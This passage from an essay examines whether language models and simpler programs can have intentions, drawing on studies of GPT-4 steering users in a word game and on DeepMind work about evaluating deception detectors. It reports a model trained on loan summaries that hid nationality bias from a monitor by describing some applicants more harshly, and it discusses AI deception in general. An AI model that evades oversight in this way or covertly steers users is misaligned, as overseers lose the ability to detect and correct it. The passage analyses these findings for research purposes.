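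Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana straight away, it stopped hinting and agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it went on hinting. By this test, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

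In another of their tests, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the experimenters added that the user already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. It would then resemble Louis, who didn't recognize his uncle. Or the sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the experimenters changed more than the outcome they meant to guarantee. This is a general difficulty with testing a language model through its prompt, because the sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model new words to respond to.

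### The case against attributing intentions to language models

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind explain why such results are hard to interpret in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want to know whether anyone could build a reliable detector for AI systems that deceive people on purpose. To test one, researchers need clear examples of deceptive and honest systems, which they can't label without knowing what a system believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues think finding this out is difficult at best, and that for current language models there may not be a definite answer.

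It can be hard to tell a plan from a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, and then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

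They raise the same question about a language model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalize. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect the second explanation to be right because the task was so narrow, but they say only further tests could show this.

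Another problem is that researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional situation, where it may be playing a deceptive character without trying to make anyone believe anything false. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, in which case a statement that looks like a lie is better understood as an honest mistake.

Someone who denies that language models have intentions can build on this by arguing that GPT-4 pursued "banana" only because it was instructed to, and would presumably have pursued "apple" if instructed to do that instead. Similarly, an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't intend to kill the king. Ward and colleagues mention a related warning from Murray Shanahan against describing AI systems with words such as "believes" and "intends", because these words encourage us to think of the systems as human.

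But where a goal comes from doesn't settle whether an agent has an intention. A shop assistant whose manager tells her to sell umbrellas may intend to sell them, even though she would have sold hats if he had asked. The actor is different because he takes care that nobody dies, whereas GPT-4 was producing real messages that could lead a user to say "banana". The stronger objection is that we don't yet know whether a model that passes one test would pass others. Smith and colleagues don't think this is hopeless, because researchers can change a model's situation in many small ways and see how its behaviour changes, which is harder to do with people or dogs.

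### The case for attributing intentions more widely

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that even much simpler systems can have intentions. It discusses programs that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. These programs have no model of the world and don't plan. Once trained, they just look up what to do.

Ashton and Franklin start from a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. On this definition, someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if:

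- she wants the result
- she believes that her action might bring it about
- she acts because of that belief.

None of these conditions mentions planning. People also do many things intentionally out of habit, without deliberating, as Mele does when he unlocks his office door. Ashton and Franklin therefore see no reason why a program has to deliberate to act intentionally.

They also have a practical argument. Some laws forbid conduct only when it has a certain aim, such as driving a competitor out of business, and fraud usually requires an intention to deceive. If nobody can ever say that a program intends something, these laws can't apply to what it does, even when it does exactly what they were meant to prevent.

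The practical argument gives us a reason to want a legal test of intention for programs. It doesn't show that programs have intentions, because lawmakers could choose a test based only on behaviour. The comparison with habit also has a gap. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who thinks that a habitual action is intentional only if the person is consciously forming a relevant intention or has formed one in the past. A program that learned entirely by trial and error has done neither. It is also unclear whether such a program meets Duff's second condition. If it has only a list of what to do in each situation, it doesn't seem to have any beliefs about what its actions will bring about.

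Language models are in a better position on this point. When asked to reason about a harder version of the game, GPT-4 wrote that the user had to say "monkey" before he would say "banana". It then steered him towards "monkey" first, and towards "banana" once he had said it. This looks more like a belief about means than anything in a list of responses, though a written explanation may not describe what produced the behaviour.

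A system's intentions may be a matter of degree. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) treats them this way, proposing an "intention quotient" for systems that make decisions under uncertainty. He means it for working out responsibility after a system has caused harm.

All these tests concern what a system is trying to bring about by its current actions. To find out whether it has intentions in Bratman's sense, we would need a test more like the navigation game. Researchers could give a language model two equally good goals, let it start on one, and then disturb it in a way that leaves the two equally good. If the model kept to its first goal, as most people did, it might do so only because it can usually read a record of everything it has done so far, and keeping to that goal is the most natural way to continue the record. Researchers could check by deleting the record and seeing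 whether the model still kept to the same goal.
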